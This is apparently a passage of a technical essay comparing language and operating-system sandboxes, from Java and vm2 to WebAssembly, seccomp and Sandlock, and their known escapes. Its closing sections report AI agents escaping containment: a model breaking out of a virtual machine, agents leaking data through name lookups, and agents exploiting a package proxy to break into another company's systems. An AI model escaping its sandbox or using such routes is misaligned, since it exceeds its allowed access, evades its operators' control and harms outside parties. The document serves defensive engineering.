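In *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (2015), Coker, Maass and colleagues examined how harmless open-source applications used the sandbox. They found that developers regularly misunderstood or misused its security mechanisms, and that ordinary programs needed only part of its flexibility. They proposed two rules restricting changes to the Security Manager and the ways a program could gain privileges. In their tests, the rules stopped a representative sample of Java 7 exploits without breaking the harmless applications. A simpler sandbox might therefore have lasted longer, but Java's developers decided to drop the sandbox altogether.

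Java 1.0 had only eight packages, and its Security Manager approved every request from local code and refused the same requests from applets. As the library grew, developers no longer wanted every local program to have access to all of it. In version 1.2 they redesigned the Security Manager to treat all code as untrusted until someone granted it specific permissions. They hoped to limit the damage from honest mistakes as well as from hostile code.

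Few people used Java's Security Manager this way. Mullan explains that developers couldn't restrict only one kind of access. To control which files an application read, they also had to list every other permission it needed. Stack inspection made this harder, because an application had to hold permissions that only its libraries used. The checks were also slow. Developers who did turn on the Security Manager often granted every permission to their code, which made it pointless.

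Java's own developers still had to support the sandbox throughout the library. Mullan and Buckley count over 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges, and any change to these methods required careful review. Permissions also interacted unexpectedly. Mullan notes that a program could sometimes perform a series of safe operations whose combined effect should have required a more powerful permission.

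By 2021 Java no longer supported applets, and in Java 17 its developers marked the Security Manager for removal. Inside Java's *JEP targeted to JDK 24* announced in November 2024 that nobody would be able to enable the Security Manager from Java 24 onward. Java 24 came out in March 2025, and older versions still support the Security Manager. According to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, a future version will remove the remaining programming interface. Mullan and Buckley offer no replacement inside Java and instead recommend containers, hypervisors and operating-system restrictions, which can also keep a program off the network and which more people know how to use.

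Most of these reasons concern maintenance work and demand, and neither proposal covers the record of exploits in any detail. Mullan and Buckley argue that most threats now come from malicious data, which the Security Manager was poorly equipped to stop. That is a sensible reason for a company that runs its own programs to give it up. But an operator who runs programs by an untrusted author faces malicious code, which the Security Manager was originally built to stop. The argument about maintenance still applies to that operator, because a sandbox of this design needs someone to review every sensitive method in a library that keeps growing.

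### Google's Caja

Scripts on a web page normally have access to everything on it, so a widget from another company can read what the visitor types. Google's Caja project tried to make such code safe to include. According to its README, embedded programs could not steal cookies, explore internal networks or redirect visitors to phishing pages. Like Joe-E, Caja relied on object capabilities.

Caja came to rely on Secure ECMAScript (SES), a restricted form of JavaScript named after the standard that defines the language. For SES to work, its developers had to know every way in which a program could refer to a global variable or turn a piece of text into running code. They missed several:

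- Google Caja reported in one advisory that SES misread variable names written with escaped characters, and did not recognise a notation that the 2015 version of JavaScript had added. Untrusted code could use such names to reach the host page's global variables.
- In November 2017, Kevin Reid (2017), in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14*, announced that browsers had added `import` expressions and asynchronous functions, which gave programs new ways to execute text as code. SES was unaware of both.

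Both advisories describe the result as "a complete breach of the Caja sandbox". After the second breach, the maintainers made Caja parse and rewrite every program, so that it accepted only the part of JavaScript that its developers understood. Unfamiliar syntax that might previously have allowed an escape would then cause an error. One drawback was that error messages no longer pointed to the right place in the original source.

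Other failures were unrelated to JavaScript's syntax. Mozilla (2015) fixed a Firefox bug that allowed code to add properties to objects after Caja had closed them to additions, even though the language guaranteed that this couldn't happen. Kevin Reid's *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* (2019) described a flaw in how Caja renamed forbidden HTML elements. Renaming an element could change how the browser interpreted the text inside it, allowing markup that Caja had not filtered to reach the page.

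Google archived the Caja project on 31 January 2021 and stopped fixing even its security problems. In the notice, Google acknowledged that Caja had not kept up with research on web security and that its own engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities. It advised users of Caja's HTML and CSS sanitisers to move to Closure, another Google toolkit. A sanitiser cleans up markup before a page displays it, so this advice was little help to sites that used Caja to run other people's JavaScript.

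SES continued under other maintainers, who still had trouble with `import`. Endo's *Disclosure of Hardened JavaScript shim (ses) vulnerability CVE-2023-39532* explains that SES failed to block `import` expressions when a program combined them with certain other syntax. On Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers, untrusted code could then act with all the user's authority. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023) lists six affected version series. The developers had known for nearly six years that `import` was dangerous, but their check still didn't recognise every way of writing it.

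### vm2 and its repeated escapes

Node.js programs can open files, use the network and start other programs. Patrik Simek began the vm2 project around 2014 to run untrusted JavaScript inside a Node process without giving it those powers. vm2 places a proxy, an object that intercepts every operation on another object, between the untrusted code and each host object it can reach. The proxies have to cover every route, because a program that gets one unprotected host object can usually follow that object's links to the rest of the host.

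In 2023, vm2's README described it as "immune to all known methods of attacks" but further down listed known ways around the sandbox. *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (Vonblankenburg, 2023) reports that GitHub published an advisory about two new escapes on 12 July 2023. Simek then ended the project, writing that the maintainers faced "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible" and that Node's growing complexity had made the work unsustainable.

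Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* (2026) counts eight security advisories in the year before the vm2 project ended, seven of them within four months. One of vm2's main contributors blamed the architecture. Node intercepts some calls from the sandbox, so their arguments arrive without the proxies that should wrap them. Because vm2's developers couldn't control how Node behaved, they could only repair individual cases.

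The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2023) listed two critical vulnerabilities affecting every version of vm2, and the library's author told developers on npm's *vm2* page not to use it in production. Many programs continued to depend on it. Snyk has recorded about 1.5 million downloads a week, though a download doesn't show that anyone used vm2 to run hostile code.

Development later resumed, and in January 2026 the maintainers fixed another critical escape. heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* explains that untrusted code could avoid the filter on callbacks from promises, the objects that JavaScript uses for results that will arrive later. NJIT's *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* reports the disclosure of a dozen critical flaws at once. The year's other discoveries show how many separate assumptions the sandbox depends on:

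- One escape worked only on version 25 of Node, according to heise's *Node.js 25*. It required a feature for handling errors from WebAssembly code, and vm2's filters did not cover the errors that arrived this way.
- An advisory from vm2 reports that its list of dangerous built-in modules omitted three that observe the whole process. If an operator allowed one of them, untrusted code could read data belonging to the host application.
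- GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* describes a flaw in the time limit. vm2 timed only its initial call to the untrusted program, but JavaScript can schedule a cleanup function to run after that call has returned.
- In late September, the threat-intelligence service OffSeq (2026) reported a critical flaw in the code that decides which outside modules a program may load.

In each of these reports, vm2 failed to contain code even though the JavaScript engine could have been working exactly as its developers intended. None of the reports describes a memory error.

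In the current README, the vm2 maintainers now promise "patches for known escape methods" instead of immunity, and a disclaimer distributed with the package warns users that untrusted code shares the host's process. Semgrep compares the repairs to whack-a-mole and advises against using the library for code that strangers submit. Like Simek in 2023, it suggests isolated-vm, which uses a feature of the JavaScript engine to give each program separate memory and objects. Semgrep also lists containers as an option and says the vm2 maintainers recommend using one.

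### Why new language features reopen a sandbox

A sandbox like vm2 or the early versions of SES starts with the full language and removes the dangerous features. Its developers therefore have to list every such feature, and the list is correct only for the version they examined. JavaScript has had a new standard every year since 2015, and browsers and Node often add features before they are standardized. When an engine gains another way to run text as code or to obtain an object, untrusted programs can use it immediately because the sandbox still enforces the old list.

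A sandbox can become vulnerable even if its own code stays the same. In 2017, an automatic update to visitors' browsers could make a site that used Caja vulnerable. Likewise, the same copy of vm2 was open to the WebAssembly escape on Node 25 but not on earlier versions.

New language features also caused trouble for the sandboxes in Java and Haskell. MethodHandles arrived in Java 7 in 2011, and 21 of the exploits in Holzinger and colleagues' collection used them. GHC's developers forgot to exclude `DerivingVia` from Safe Haskell. The problem is harder in JavaScript because the people who extend the language and its engines mostly don't maintain the sandboxes. A committee may add a feature that is safe for ordinary web pages but breaks an assumption in a sandbox library.

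Accepting only known syntax, as Caja did from 2017, prevents new grammar from causing this problem but gives less protection against features that need no new grammar. For example, the cleanup functions that escaped vm2's time limit belong to an ordinary built-in object, and a program can catch errors from WebAssembly with a kind of `catch` statement that JavaScript has had for decades. A sandbox can also remove every built-in object that isn't on an approved list, but its developers then have to understand how the remaining objects behave in each new engine.

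An operator who never updates the engine avoids new features but also misses fixes for memory errors, which give a program a more direct way out of the sandbox.

A separate interpreter for a smaller language doesn't guarantee containment either. SCI, an interpreter for Clojure, by default gives programs no way to read or write files. But its maintainer, Borkent, warns in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* that a handful of its standard functions can read any property of a JavaScript value, which is enough to reach the host when SCI runs on JavaScript. Borkent excludes SCI on the Java Virtual Machine from the warning. The language's rules are the same on both platforms, but on JavaScript its values are connected to a more permissive environment.

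### Python's rexec and pysandbox

Python's standard library once included a sandbox, the `rexec` module, which ran code with restricted versions of `import`, `open` and other built-in functions. In 2001, Python 2.2 introduced a new kind of class that unified built-in types with programmers' own classes. This also gave programs new ways to get from an object they held to objects outside their restricted environment. Python's developers disabled `rexec` in version 2.3, explaining in the release notes that nobody had the time or interest to repair it, and left it out of Python 3.

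Victor Stinner, a core developer of Python, tried again in 2010 with pysandbox. It ran untrusted programs in Python's usual interpreter, hid the attributes and functions that could lead out of the sandbox, and wrapped objects from outside in proxies. Other developers told Stinner the design was unsafe. In November 2013, after three years of work and a series of escapes, Stinner agreed and called pysandbox "broken by design" on Python's development mailing list.

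Stinner's main reason was introspection, which lets a program examine its own objects and move between them. Python offers so much of it that no one could be confident of having blocked every path. The interpreter was also too large to audit, with more than 126,000 lines of C in its core, and a single bug in any of them could defeat the sandbox. The protections forbade even deleting an item from a dictionary, and they made Python so awkward to use that pysandbox was of little use for anything beyond simple arithmetic.

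Stinner concluded that developers should run Python inside a sandbox instead of building one into the language. Java's developers later gave the same advice, though mostly because of the effort a built-in sandbox required.

### A Python sandbox with isolated layers

Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues (2010), in *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code*, designed a sandbox on the assumption that its libraries would have bugs. They had found about 1,800 native methods spread across some 500 objects in Java's library, so privileged code was mixed in with the rest. The code that restored saved `Calendar` objects was memory-safe Java, but a past flaw in it let an attacker install a new security policy and gain every privilege permanently.

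The sandbox built by Cappos and colleagues runs a subset of Python called Repy. It checks the source of each program before running it and accepts only constructs on an approved list, as some interpreters made for AI agents also do. A small trusted component, which they call the sandbox kernel, provides 32 capabilities, including 13 network functions and 6 functions for files in one directory. Libraries written in Repy, outside the kernel, provide features such as `import`, logging, XML parsing and web connections. An attacker who exploits a bug in one of these libraries gains at most the capabilities that library already had.

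An operator can add restrictions by placing further layers between the kernel and the program. For example, to let a program contact only two servers, the operator can add a layer that wraps the kernel's connection function in a function that checks the address. The layer passes only the wrapped version upwards, so the program and its libraries have no reference to the original and must use the restricted version.

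Each function that crosses between layers has a contract, which lists the types of its arguments and result and the errors it may raise. The sandbox stops the program if a call breaks the contract. It also copies any changeable data that crosses the boundary. Without the copy, a program could submit a permitted address and then change it between the check and the connection. A crossing takes roughly 6 to 15 microseconds, about a thousandth as long as a call between separate processes took with the method tested for comparison.

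Cappos and colleagues evaluated the design by assessing what effect each of 36 known Java vulnerabilities would have had in their sandbox. Three of the researchers judged every case independently and then settled their disagreements.

| Expected result in the layered sandbox | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The design prevents it | 14 |
| The program stops with an error or hangs | 3 |
| The sandbox's network policy already permits the behaviour | 5 |
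| No single clear equivalent | 5 |
| Specific to Java's virtual machine | 6 |
| Too little information | 3 |

Of the 22 vulnerabilities with a clear equivalent, 17 would at worst have caused an error or a hang. The other five all involved network connections, which the sandbox allowed because researchers used it to study networks. To prevent such connections, an operator would have to add a layer.

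The findings are less complete for the most serious vulnerabilities, the 16 of the 36 that let attackers run arbitrary code or read files across the machine. The layers would have stopped eight of these, but the researchers couldn't determine whether they would have stopped the other eight. Six of those undetermined cases were flaws in Java's bytecode verifier. Repy has no such verifier because it passes source code rather than bytecode to Python's interpreter, but its security depends on that interpreter just as Java's depends on its verifier.

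The sandbox's own designers did this exercise on paper, using bugs from a different system. They also ran the sandbox for 20 months on a network of donated computers that grew into the thousands, but they don't describe any systematic attempt to break it. The evidence supports the fairly specific claim that isolating library code can make most of its bugs harmless. Repy ran on the same C interpreter that Stinner later judged too large to trust, and the layers can't protect the host from a memory error in that interpreter.

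### A memory error under Redis's Lua scripts

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory, and its users can run short programs inside the server. They write these programs in Lua, a small scripting language that is popular because it is easy to embed in other software. Lua is memory-safe, and Redis gives scripts no functions for opening files or network connections. This combination is very close to the baseline strategy that Babcock and colleagues described.

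In October 2025, Redis's developers disclosed a flaw, given the maximum severity score of 10, that let scripts escape the Lua sandbox. The Lua interpreter, which is written in C, could free an object that a script could still use. By manipulating the garbage collector, a user with permission to run scripts could trigger the error and potentially execute native code on the server. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the flaw, named it RediShell and estimated that it had been in the code for about 13 years.

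The interpreter failed to implement Lua's rules correctly, so a hostile script didn't need a forbidden function or a gap in the rules themselves. Isolated library layers would not have helped, because the garbage collector is part of the interpreter beneath them.

Redis had already restricted its scripts for a related reason in 2015, when its developers stopped scripts from loading Lua bytecode because hostile bytecode could corrupt the interpreter's memory. Lua's developers had tried to verify bytecode in an earlier version, as Java does, but they dropped the verifier from Lua 5.2 and now warn programmers not to load bytecode from untrusted sources. Redis could remove bytecode loading, which ordinary scripts didn't need, but not the garbage collector.

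The developers released repaired versions and told operators who couldn't upgrade immediately to block the commands that run scripts. Until operators did one or the other, the protection of everything outside the interpreter depended on how they had configured the machine. A script that took control of the server process gained that process's access to files and the network. An operator could limit which files the process could read, but couldn't block all its connections, because a database server has to communicate with its clients.

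## How deployed runtimes refuse network access

Redis's developers relied on the Lua interpreter to keep scripts off the network. Other systems block network access in the runtime's library, in the instruction format, in a verifier inside the kernel, or at the point where the kernel receives system calls. The location determines what an attacker has to break to reach the network.

Suppose an operator asks a stranger for a program that adds up the sales records in a folder and saves the total there. The stranger secretly wants a copy of the records. The program could try to:

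- connect directly to the stranger's server;
- start another program that makes the connection;
- load a native library that makes the system call itself;
- exploit a memory error in the runtime and run its own machine code;
- look up a host name that contains some of the data;
- send the data through a server that the operator allows;
- leave a file in the folder for a more powerful program to run later.

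### Permission flags in Deno and Node.js

Deno, like Node.js, runs JavaScript outside the browser. Under Deno, a program can't use files, the network, environment variables or other programs unless the operator allows it. The command `deno run --allow-net=example.com totals.ts` lets the program contact one host. Without that flag, trying to open a connection or look up a host name raises an error.

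According to its documentation, Deno enforces these rules without depending on the operating system. All code on a thread has the same permissions, so, unlike in Joe-E, an operator can't give one library a connection and deny it to another. This also lets Deno allow programs to run text as code freely, because the new code has no more permissions than the old. Deno's developers therefore don't have to find every way of executing text, which Caja's developers had to do.

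Two Deno flags effectively cancel the limits set by the others. With `--allow-run`, a program can start other programs, which don't inherit its restrictions. With `--allow-ffi`, it can load native libraries, whose machine code can open connections without passing Deno's checks. Deno advises operators to treat either flag as equivalent to granting every permission. It also warns against letting a program write to a folder that contains an executable it may run, since the program could replace that executable.

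Deno makes some network requests without needing permission. Before a program starts, Deno fetches the modules named in its import statements if they are npm packages or come from one of seven listed sites, which Deno's developers don't expect anyone to be able to use to steal data. An address fixed in the source can't contain records that the program hasn't read yet, and an address that the program assembles as it runs requires a separate permission. Deno also checks a server for updates up to once a day.

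File access can let a program do more than read and write ordinary files, because Linux presents parts of a process's memory and settings as files. Vulners' *CVE-2024-34346* describes how programs with access to the whole file system could gain the equivalent of other Deno permissions, in one case all of them. Deno now requires a program to have full permissions before it can follow a symbolic link into the system directories involved.

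For untrusted code, Deno recommends combining restricted permissions, a separate worker thread, operating-system restrictions and a virtual machine or similar sandbox. Operators may also need to replace Deno before long. In October 2026, Deno announced that it was joining Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its worldwide network. Willison (2026), in *Deno is joining Cloudflare*, quotes the plan to stop developing the runtime after another year of fixes.

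Node.js has a similar permission system, which its developers declared stable in January 2025. The `--permission` flag turns it on, and `--allow-net` then permits networking, but Willison notes that operators can't limit a program to particular hosts. Node.js' *Permissions* describes the system as a "seat belt" that keeps trusted code from using resources by accident. The document warns that malicious code can bypass the system and that Node.js trusts any code it is asked to run.

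The Node.js developers also list specific gaps. A program can use the file functions on a file descriptor that is already open, which may refer to a connection, without a permission check. Withdrawing a permission while a program runs doesn't close the connections it has already opened. A program with no permissions can also interfere with the same user's other Node.js processes, and the developers consider it the operating system's responsibility to prevent this.

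Because Node.js checks permissions separately in each function that reaches a resource, a single missing check leaves a hole. Its developers fixed several in 2026:

- In January, they fixed a flaw that let programs without network permission connect to Unix domain sockets, which link programs on the same machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-21636 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes it.
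- Node.js' *March 2026 Security Releases* (2026) covers the matching flaw for programs that accept such connections.
- Node.js' *Wednesday, July 29, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) lists three flaws in file permissions. In the most serious, an error in comparing paths gave programs access to files outside the permitted folders.

The developers make no promises about malicious code, but they fix these flaws because attackers can also exploit them by giving hostile input to a harmless program. In the January case, an attacker could make such a program connect to a local service by supplying a web address. Java's developers had the same problem on a larger scale with the Security Manager.

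### WebAssembly's memory and imports

Compilers for C, C++, Rust, Go, Python and many other languages can produce WebAssembly code. A WebAssembly program, called a module, runs in software called an engine. A module can calculate, use its own memory and call functions, but the format has no instruction for making a system call.

A module's memory is an array of L bytes, numbered from 0. An instruction that reads memory takes an address a from the program and adds an offset o that the compiler wrote into the instruction. To read n bytes, the engine requires

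> a + o + n ≤ L.

If the condition is false, the module traps, which means it stops with an error. For example, if L is 65,536 and a module tries to read 4 bytes starting at address 65,534, the sum is 65,538. The module traps, even though the first two bytes are within its memory. The engine calculates the sum with enough digits that a large address can't wrap around to a small one.

Comparing numbers before every access would slow programs down, so engines often use the processor's memory protection instead. Addresses and offsets in the original format have 32 bits, so a + o is always less than 2³³, or 8 gibibytes. On a 64-bit computer, the engine can reserve slightly more than that for each module and mark everything beyond the first L bytes as inaccessible. The processor then stops any access past the end. WebAssembly 3.0, published in September 2025, also allows 64-bit addresses. Engines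 can't reserve enough space for those, so they generally have to compare the numbers before each access.

The module's instructions and return addresses are outside this array, so the module can't overwrite them. If it calls a function through a variable, it supplies a position in a table, and the engine checks that the position exists and that the function there has the expected type. A C program compiled to WebAssembly can still overflow one of its own buffers and damage another, but it can't use the overflow to execute instructions that were never in the module.

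A module lists every outside function it needs. The sales program might begin like this:

```wasm
(module
  (import "host" "read_record" (func (param i32 i32) (result i32)))
  (import "host" "write_total" (func (param i64)))
  (memory 1)
  ;; the module's own functions follow
)
```

The engine enforces the list in three steps:

1. It numbers the functions. Here `read_record` is 0, `write_total` is 1, and the module's own functions start at 2. Before running anything, the engine rejects the module if a call uses a number that doesn't exist or arguments of the wrong types.
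2. The host, which is the program that embeds the engine, supplies a function for each import. If one is missing or has the wrong type, the module doesn't start.
3. While the module runs, it can call only these numbered functions and any others that the host hands it later. It can't create a reference to a host function from a number or a name.

An operator can therefore learn from the import list which outside functions the module could call. A text search of a Python program can't establish this. The operator still has to know what each supplied function does. Outside browsers, many engines offer the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), a standard set of functions for using files and, in newer versions, network sockets. If the host supplies the socket functions, the module can use the network.

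### Proofs about WebAssembly and flaws in its compilers

WebAssembly's designers published a formal semantics in 2017. Conrad Watt then checked a proof of type soundness with the proof assistant Isabelle and found errors in the draft specification, which its editors corrected. The proof covers only the specification, so an error in the compiler that translates a module into machine code can still remove the protection.

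Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, describe two compilers that address this. The first, vWasm, works in three stages. An initial stage translates WebAssembly into an intermediate language, a sandboxing stage adds protections, and a printer writes the result as instructions for ordinary x86-64 processors. The main theorem concerns the sandboxing stage. In simplified form, it is:

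> for every number of steps n, eval(n, c′, s).ok = AllOk.

Here c′ is the code the stage produces, s is the state of the machine when the code starts, and eval runs the code for n steps. The field `ok` stays AllOk only until something invalid happens, such as an access to memory outside the module's. The theorem assumes that the starting state is valid, the sandbox has a reasonable size, and execution starts at a proper place in the code. The proof also shows that a program can't jump past the checks the compiler inserted.

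The theorem doesn't guarantee that the code gives the right answer. If the initial stage mistranslates the sales program, the total may be wrong, but the program still can't access anything outside its memory. Bosamiya and colleagues could therefore leave that stage unverified. Users have to trust the printer, which is simple, and the researchers' mathematical model of the processor.

The second compiler, rWasm, translates modules into Rust without any unsafe code and relies on the Rust compiler to enforce memory safety. If Rust's guarantees hold, the resulting program can't access memory outside the module, even if rWasm contains mistakes. This protection depends on the Rust compiler, which has known soundness bugs. Those bugs are probably harder to trigger here than in ordinary Rust, because a hostile author writes only WebAssembly and rWasm determines which Rust constructs are used.

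Verification took a lot of labour but had little effect on speed. vWasm required about two person-years of work, compared with one person-month for rWasm. On a set of 30 benchmark programs, vWasm's sandboxing stage changed the running time by only 0.2%. vWasm is slower than ordinary compilers mainly because its unverified stage does little optimisation, while rWasm is competitive with compilers built for speed.

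Most people run WebAssembly in unverified engines. Bosamiya and colleagues list several flaws from 2017 to 2021 that hostile modules could exploit. These include errors in Safari and Chrome that allowed reads outside the module's memory, and an integer overflow in Safari that could let an attacker run arbitrary code. In 2021, an error in an optimisation let modules escape from Lucet and Wasmtime, two engines for use outside browsers. In November 2025, Wasmtime's developers fixed an unsound function in the Rust interface for host programs. The function exposed memory that several WebAssembly threads could change at once as if Rust code could safely read it directly.

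Writing Wasmtime in Rust didn't prevent the 2021 escape, because Rust's rules protect the compiler's own data while it runs but don't apply to the machine code it produces. That code can be wrong even if the compiler never makes a memory error.

Samuel Groß, who works on Google's JavaScript engine V8, argued in 2024 that its vulnerabilities are rarely ordinary memory errors. Most are subtle logic errors that an attacker can turn into memory corruption, for example when the compiler removes a bounds check that was needed. Rewriting V8 in Rust would therefore prevent few of them. Removing the compilers wouldn't be enough either, since about half of the exploited bugs were in other parts of the engine. Groß accepted that combining the two changes could work, but estimated that demanding programs would run 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse.

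That drawback is too great for a browser but may be acceptable for a program that adds up sales records. Groß's argument also applies to engines that generate machine code, but it doesn't justify writing an image decoder in C++. The V8 team assumes that attackers will corrupt the engine's memory and limits what they can reach from there. V8 keeps JavaScript objects in one reserved region and replaces most memory addresses with positions inside that region or in a protected table, which slows it by about 1%.

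### Isolates without outbound access

V8 can run several programs in one process by giving each an isolate, which has its own memory and global objects. Cloudflare uses isolates to run many customers' programs on the same machine, because they start much faster than separate processes or virtual machines. Since 2025, a program on Cloudflare's platform has been able to create a new isolate for code it has just received, such as code from a language model. If the program sets `globalOutbound` to `null`, the new code gets an error whenever it tries to open a connection. The new code can then communicate only through objects that the program gives it.

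Cloudflare's use of V8 isolates is close to the object-capability languages, and much simpler than vm2's system of proxies, because a new isolate starts with no host objects. But isolates in one process share an address space, so a bug in V8 could let one program read another's data. Cloudflare therefore runs the whole process in a Linux sandbox that has no direct access to files or the network, and sends requests through a separate process. An attacker who took over the first process couldn't open a connection directly, but might still be able to send requests through the second, because legitimate programs need it to do the same.

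### The eBPF verifier

Linux can run small programs inside its kernel, where they filter packets or record events. These programs use an instruction format called eBPF. The processor doesn't isolate them from the rest of the kernel, so the kernel checks each program before loading it.

The verifier goes through the possible paths of the program and tracks what each register can contain. If a program reads one byte from a packet, the verifier records that the value is between 0 and 255. If the program then exits whenever the value is greater than 15, the verifier narrows the range on the remaining path to between 0 and 15, and allows the program to use the value as an index into a 16-byte array. Without that test, the verifier would reject the program. It also rejects programs that it can't show will finish within a fixed number of steps.

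Like a WebAssembly module, an eBPF program can call only the functions its host provides. The host is the kernel, which provides different functions to different types of program. A program that handles network traffic can forward packets, while one that records events has no function for sending them.

Containment depends on the verifier calculating the ranges correctly. In 2020 and 2021, researchers found errors in how the verifier tracked 32-bit numbers. It could treat a large value as small, and so accept a program that accessed forbidden kernel memory. By default, Linux now lets only privileged users load eBPF programs. The kernel's developers still use the verifier to catch mistakes by administrators and their software, but most systems no longer rely on it to contain code from ordinary users.

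### What the operating system enforces

Any user can still restrict their own processes with seccomp, a Linux feature that uses filters written in eBPF's much simpler predecessor. The kernel runs the filter before carrying out each system call, and the filter also applies to every program that the process starts. If the filter forbids creating sockets, any attempt to create one fails, regardless of which code makes it.

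A seccomp filter can read the numbers that a program passes to the kernel, but not data elsewhere in the program's memory. A connection's destination is stored there, so the filter can block all connections but can't make an exception for one destination. Like a JavaScript sandbox, a filter can also become outdated. In 2019, Linux gained io_uring, which lets programs place requests in a shared queue instead of making a system call for each. Operators who block network calls one by one must also block io_uring.

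A network namespace gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, routes and firewall rules. A new namespace contains only an inactive loopback interface, so programs inside have no route to another machine. They may still reach local services through Unix domain sockets that appear as files, the kind of connection that Node.js's developers overlooked. A firewall allows some destinations and blocks others. It can also run on a separate machine, where it keeps working even if an attacker takes over the kernel of the machine running the program.

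*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines several of these mechanisms to restrict code that AI agents run on developers' computers. It uses Landlock, a Linux feature that any user can apply, to limit which files a program can open and which network ports it can connect to. Landlock doesn't distinguish between hosts, so when a rule specifies a host, the kernel pauses the connection while a supervising process checks whether to allow it.

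The supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it let the original call continue, the kernel would read the destination again from the program's memory, where another thread might have changed it. Repy copies data that crosses between its layers for the same reason. Sandlock also looks up each permitted host name once, at the start, so that nobody can later redirect the name to another machine.

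Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time, compared with the roughly 300 milliseconds Wang and Zheng list for Docker, a common container system. Speed is one of the main reasons for using a language sandbox, so Sandlock's short delay weakens the case for relying on a language sandbox alone. But Sandlock's design trusts the kernel, the supervisor and the software that runs the agent, and it treats kernel flaws as out of scope.

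Many agents don't have even this separation. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular agent programs, including OpenClaw. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input, so an attacker who took over the input code could also bypass the file rules.

The table compares four arrangements for the sales program. Under Deno, the program may read and write only its folder. The WebAssembly module has just the two imports shown earlier. In the last two columns, ordinary JavaScript runs without language restrictions, but the operating system controls the network.

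| The program tries to | Deno | WebAssembly | No sockets, empty namespace | Firewall that allows one package server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to the stranger's server | Error | No function for it | Fails | Fails |
| Start another program to connect | Error | No function for it | Starts, but can't connect | Starts, but can't connect |
| Use a native library | Error | No function for it | Loads, but can't connect | Loads, but can't connect |
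| Exploit a memory error in the runtime | May succeed | May succeed | Can't connect without a kernel flaw | Can't reach the stranger's server directly |
| Put data in a name lookup | Error | No function for it | Fails | Succeeds if lookups are allowed |
| Send data to the package server | Error | No function for it | Fails | Succeeds |
| Leave a file for another program | Succeeds | Can save only a number | Succeeds | Succeeds |

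The language restrictions and the kernel's restrictions fail in different cases, so an operator gains a lot by using both. Neither Deno nor the kernel stops the program from leaving a dangerous file in the folder, because the program needs to write there. WebAssembly does better here only because the host function `write_total` accepts nothing but a number. Replacing it with a general function for writing files would remove that advantage.

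A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than these process restrictions, but it can fail too. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which tested whether an OpenAI cybersecurity model could escape from a virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough for the company to conclude that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such an agent. Trail of Bits blamed the amount of software exposed to the agent, since even adding a display gave the model more to attack. Operators can reduce this risk by removing features the program doesn't need.

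### Permitted routes that carry data

The missing checks in Node.js, the errors in WebAssembly compilers and the flaws in virtual machines are all failures to enforce a rule, and developers can fix them without changing the rule. In other cases, every check works as intended, but the data leaves by a route the operator allowed. Moon and Varshney's condition of effect exclusivity fails in these cases because the framework's model omits an effect of the permitted action.

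An operator who blocks connections but allows name lookups leaves the program a way to communicate. When the program asks for a host's address, the request may pass through several servers to one controlled by the name's owner, who can read it. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused some training in September 2026 after an agent used name lookups to reach a chatbot on another network.

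An approved server can also pass data on. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that researchers at the security company AIR found this problem in Vercel Sandbox, which developers use to run code from AI agents. A program could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate, and the server would contact a machine that the attacker controlled while handling it. The sandbox itself never connected to that machine, so its list of approved destinations worked correctly. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the method, and Vercel told the researchers that it didn't yet know how to fix the problem.

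An attacker can sometimes exploit an approved service that is working as designed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes its sandboxes and some of the risks the company missed. Willison highlights one of them, that data could leave through the file-upload service of Anthropic's own API. The operator can't block that API's host because the agent needs it to reach its model. Wang and Zheng similarly note that one address can serve both an approved site and an attacker's.

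A program can transmit data without network access if it can write a file that other software trusts. In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published a series of findings about AI coding agents. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes how an agent stayed in its sandbox and wrote a file to the project folder, which a trusted program outside then acted on. Neither a stricter system-call filter nor a memory-safe language would have prevented this. The outside program has to treat files from the sandbox as untrusted, or a person has to inspect them first.

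Operators can narrow the other routes with Sandlock, which can restrict a program to particular types of web request and particular pages on a host. For encrypted connections, the program has to accept a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic. Sandlock can also divide a task into stages, so that one stage reads private data without a network connection and another has a connection but never receives the data.

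Willison describes running the agent outside the sandbox and only its code inside, so that the operator can restrict the code's connections separately. In some of these systems, a proxy also adds passwords and access keys to approved requests after they leave the sandbox. The code never holds the real keys, so it can't send them anywhere. This doesn't protect the sales records, because the program has to read them.

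System-level enforcement failed several times in 2026. Agents at OpenAI were allowed to connect only to a package proxy, but they escaped through previously unknown flaws in it and broke into another company's systems. In Anthropic's tests, models entered real systems because a misunderstanding had left internet access on.

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sees failures by people as well as software in the OpenAI case. One of the company's teams saw an agent post to a message board that the agents had made inside the proxy in late May, but did nothing. Staff acted only in July, after the agents' traffic crashed the proxy, and they rebuilt it without fixing a known flaw in its Linux kernel.

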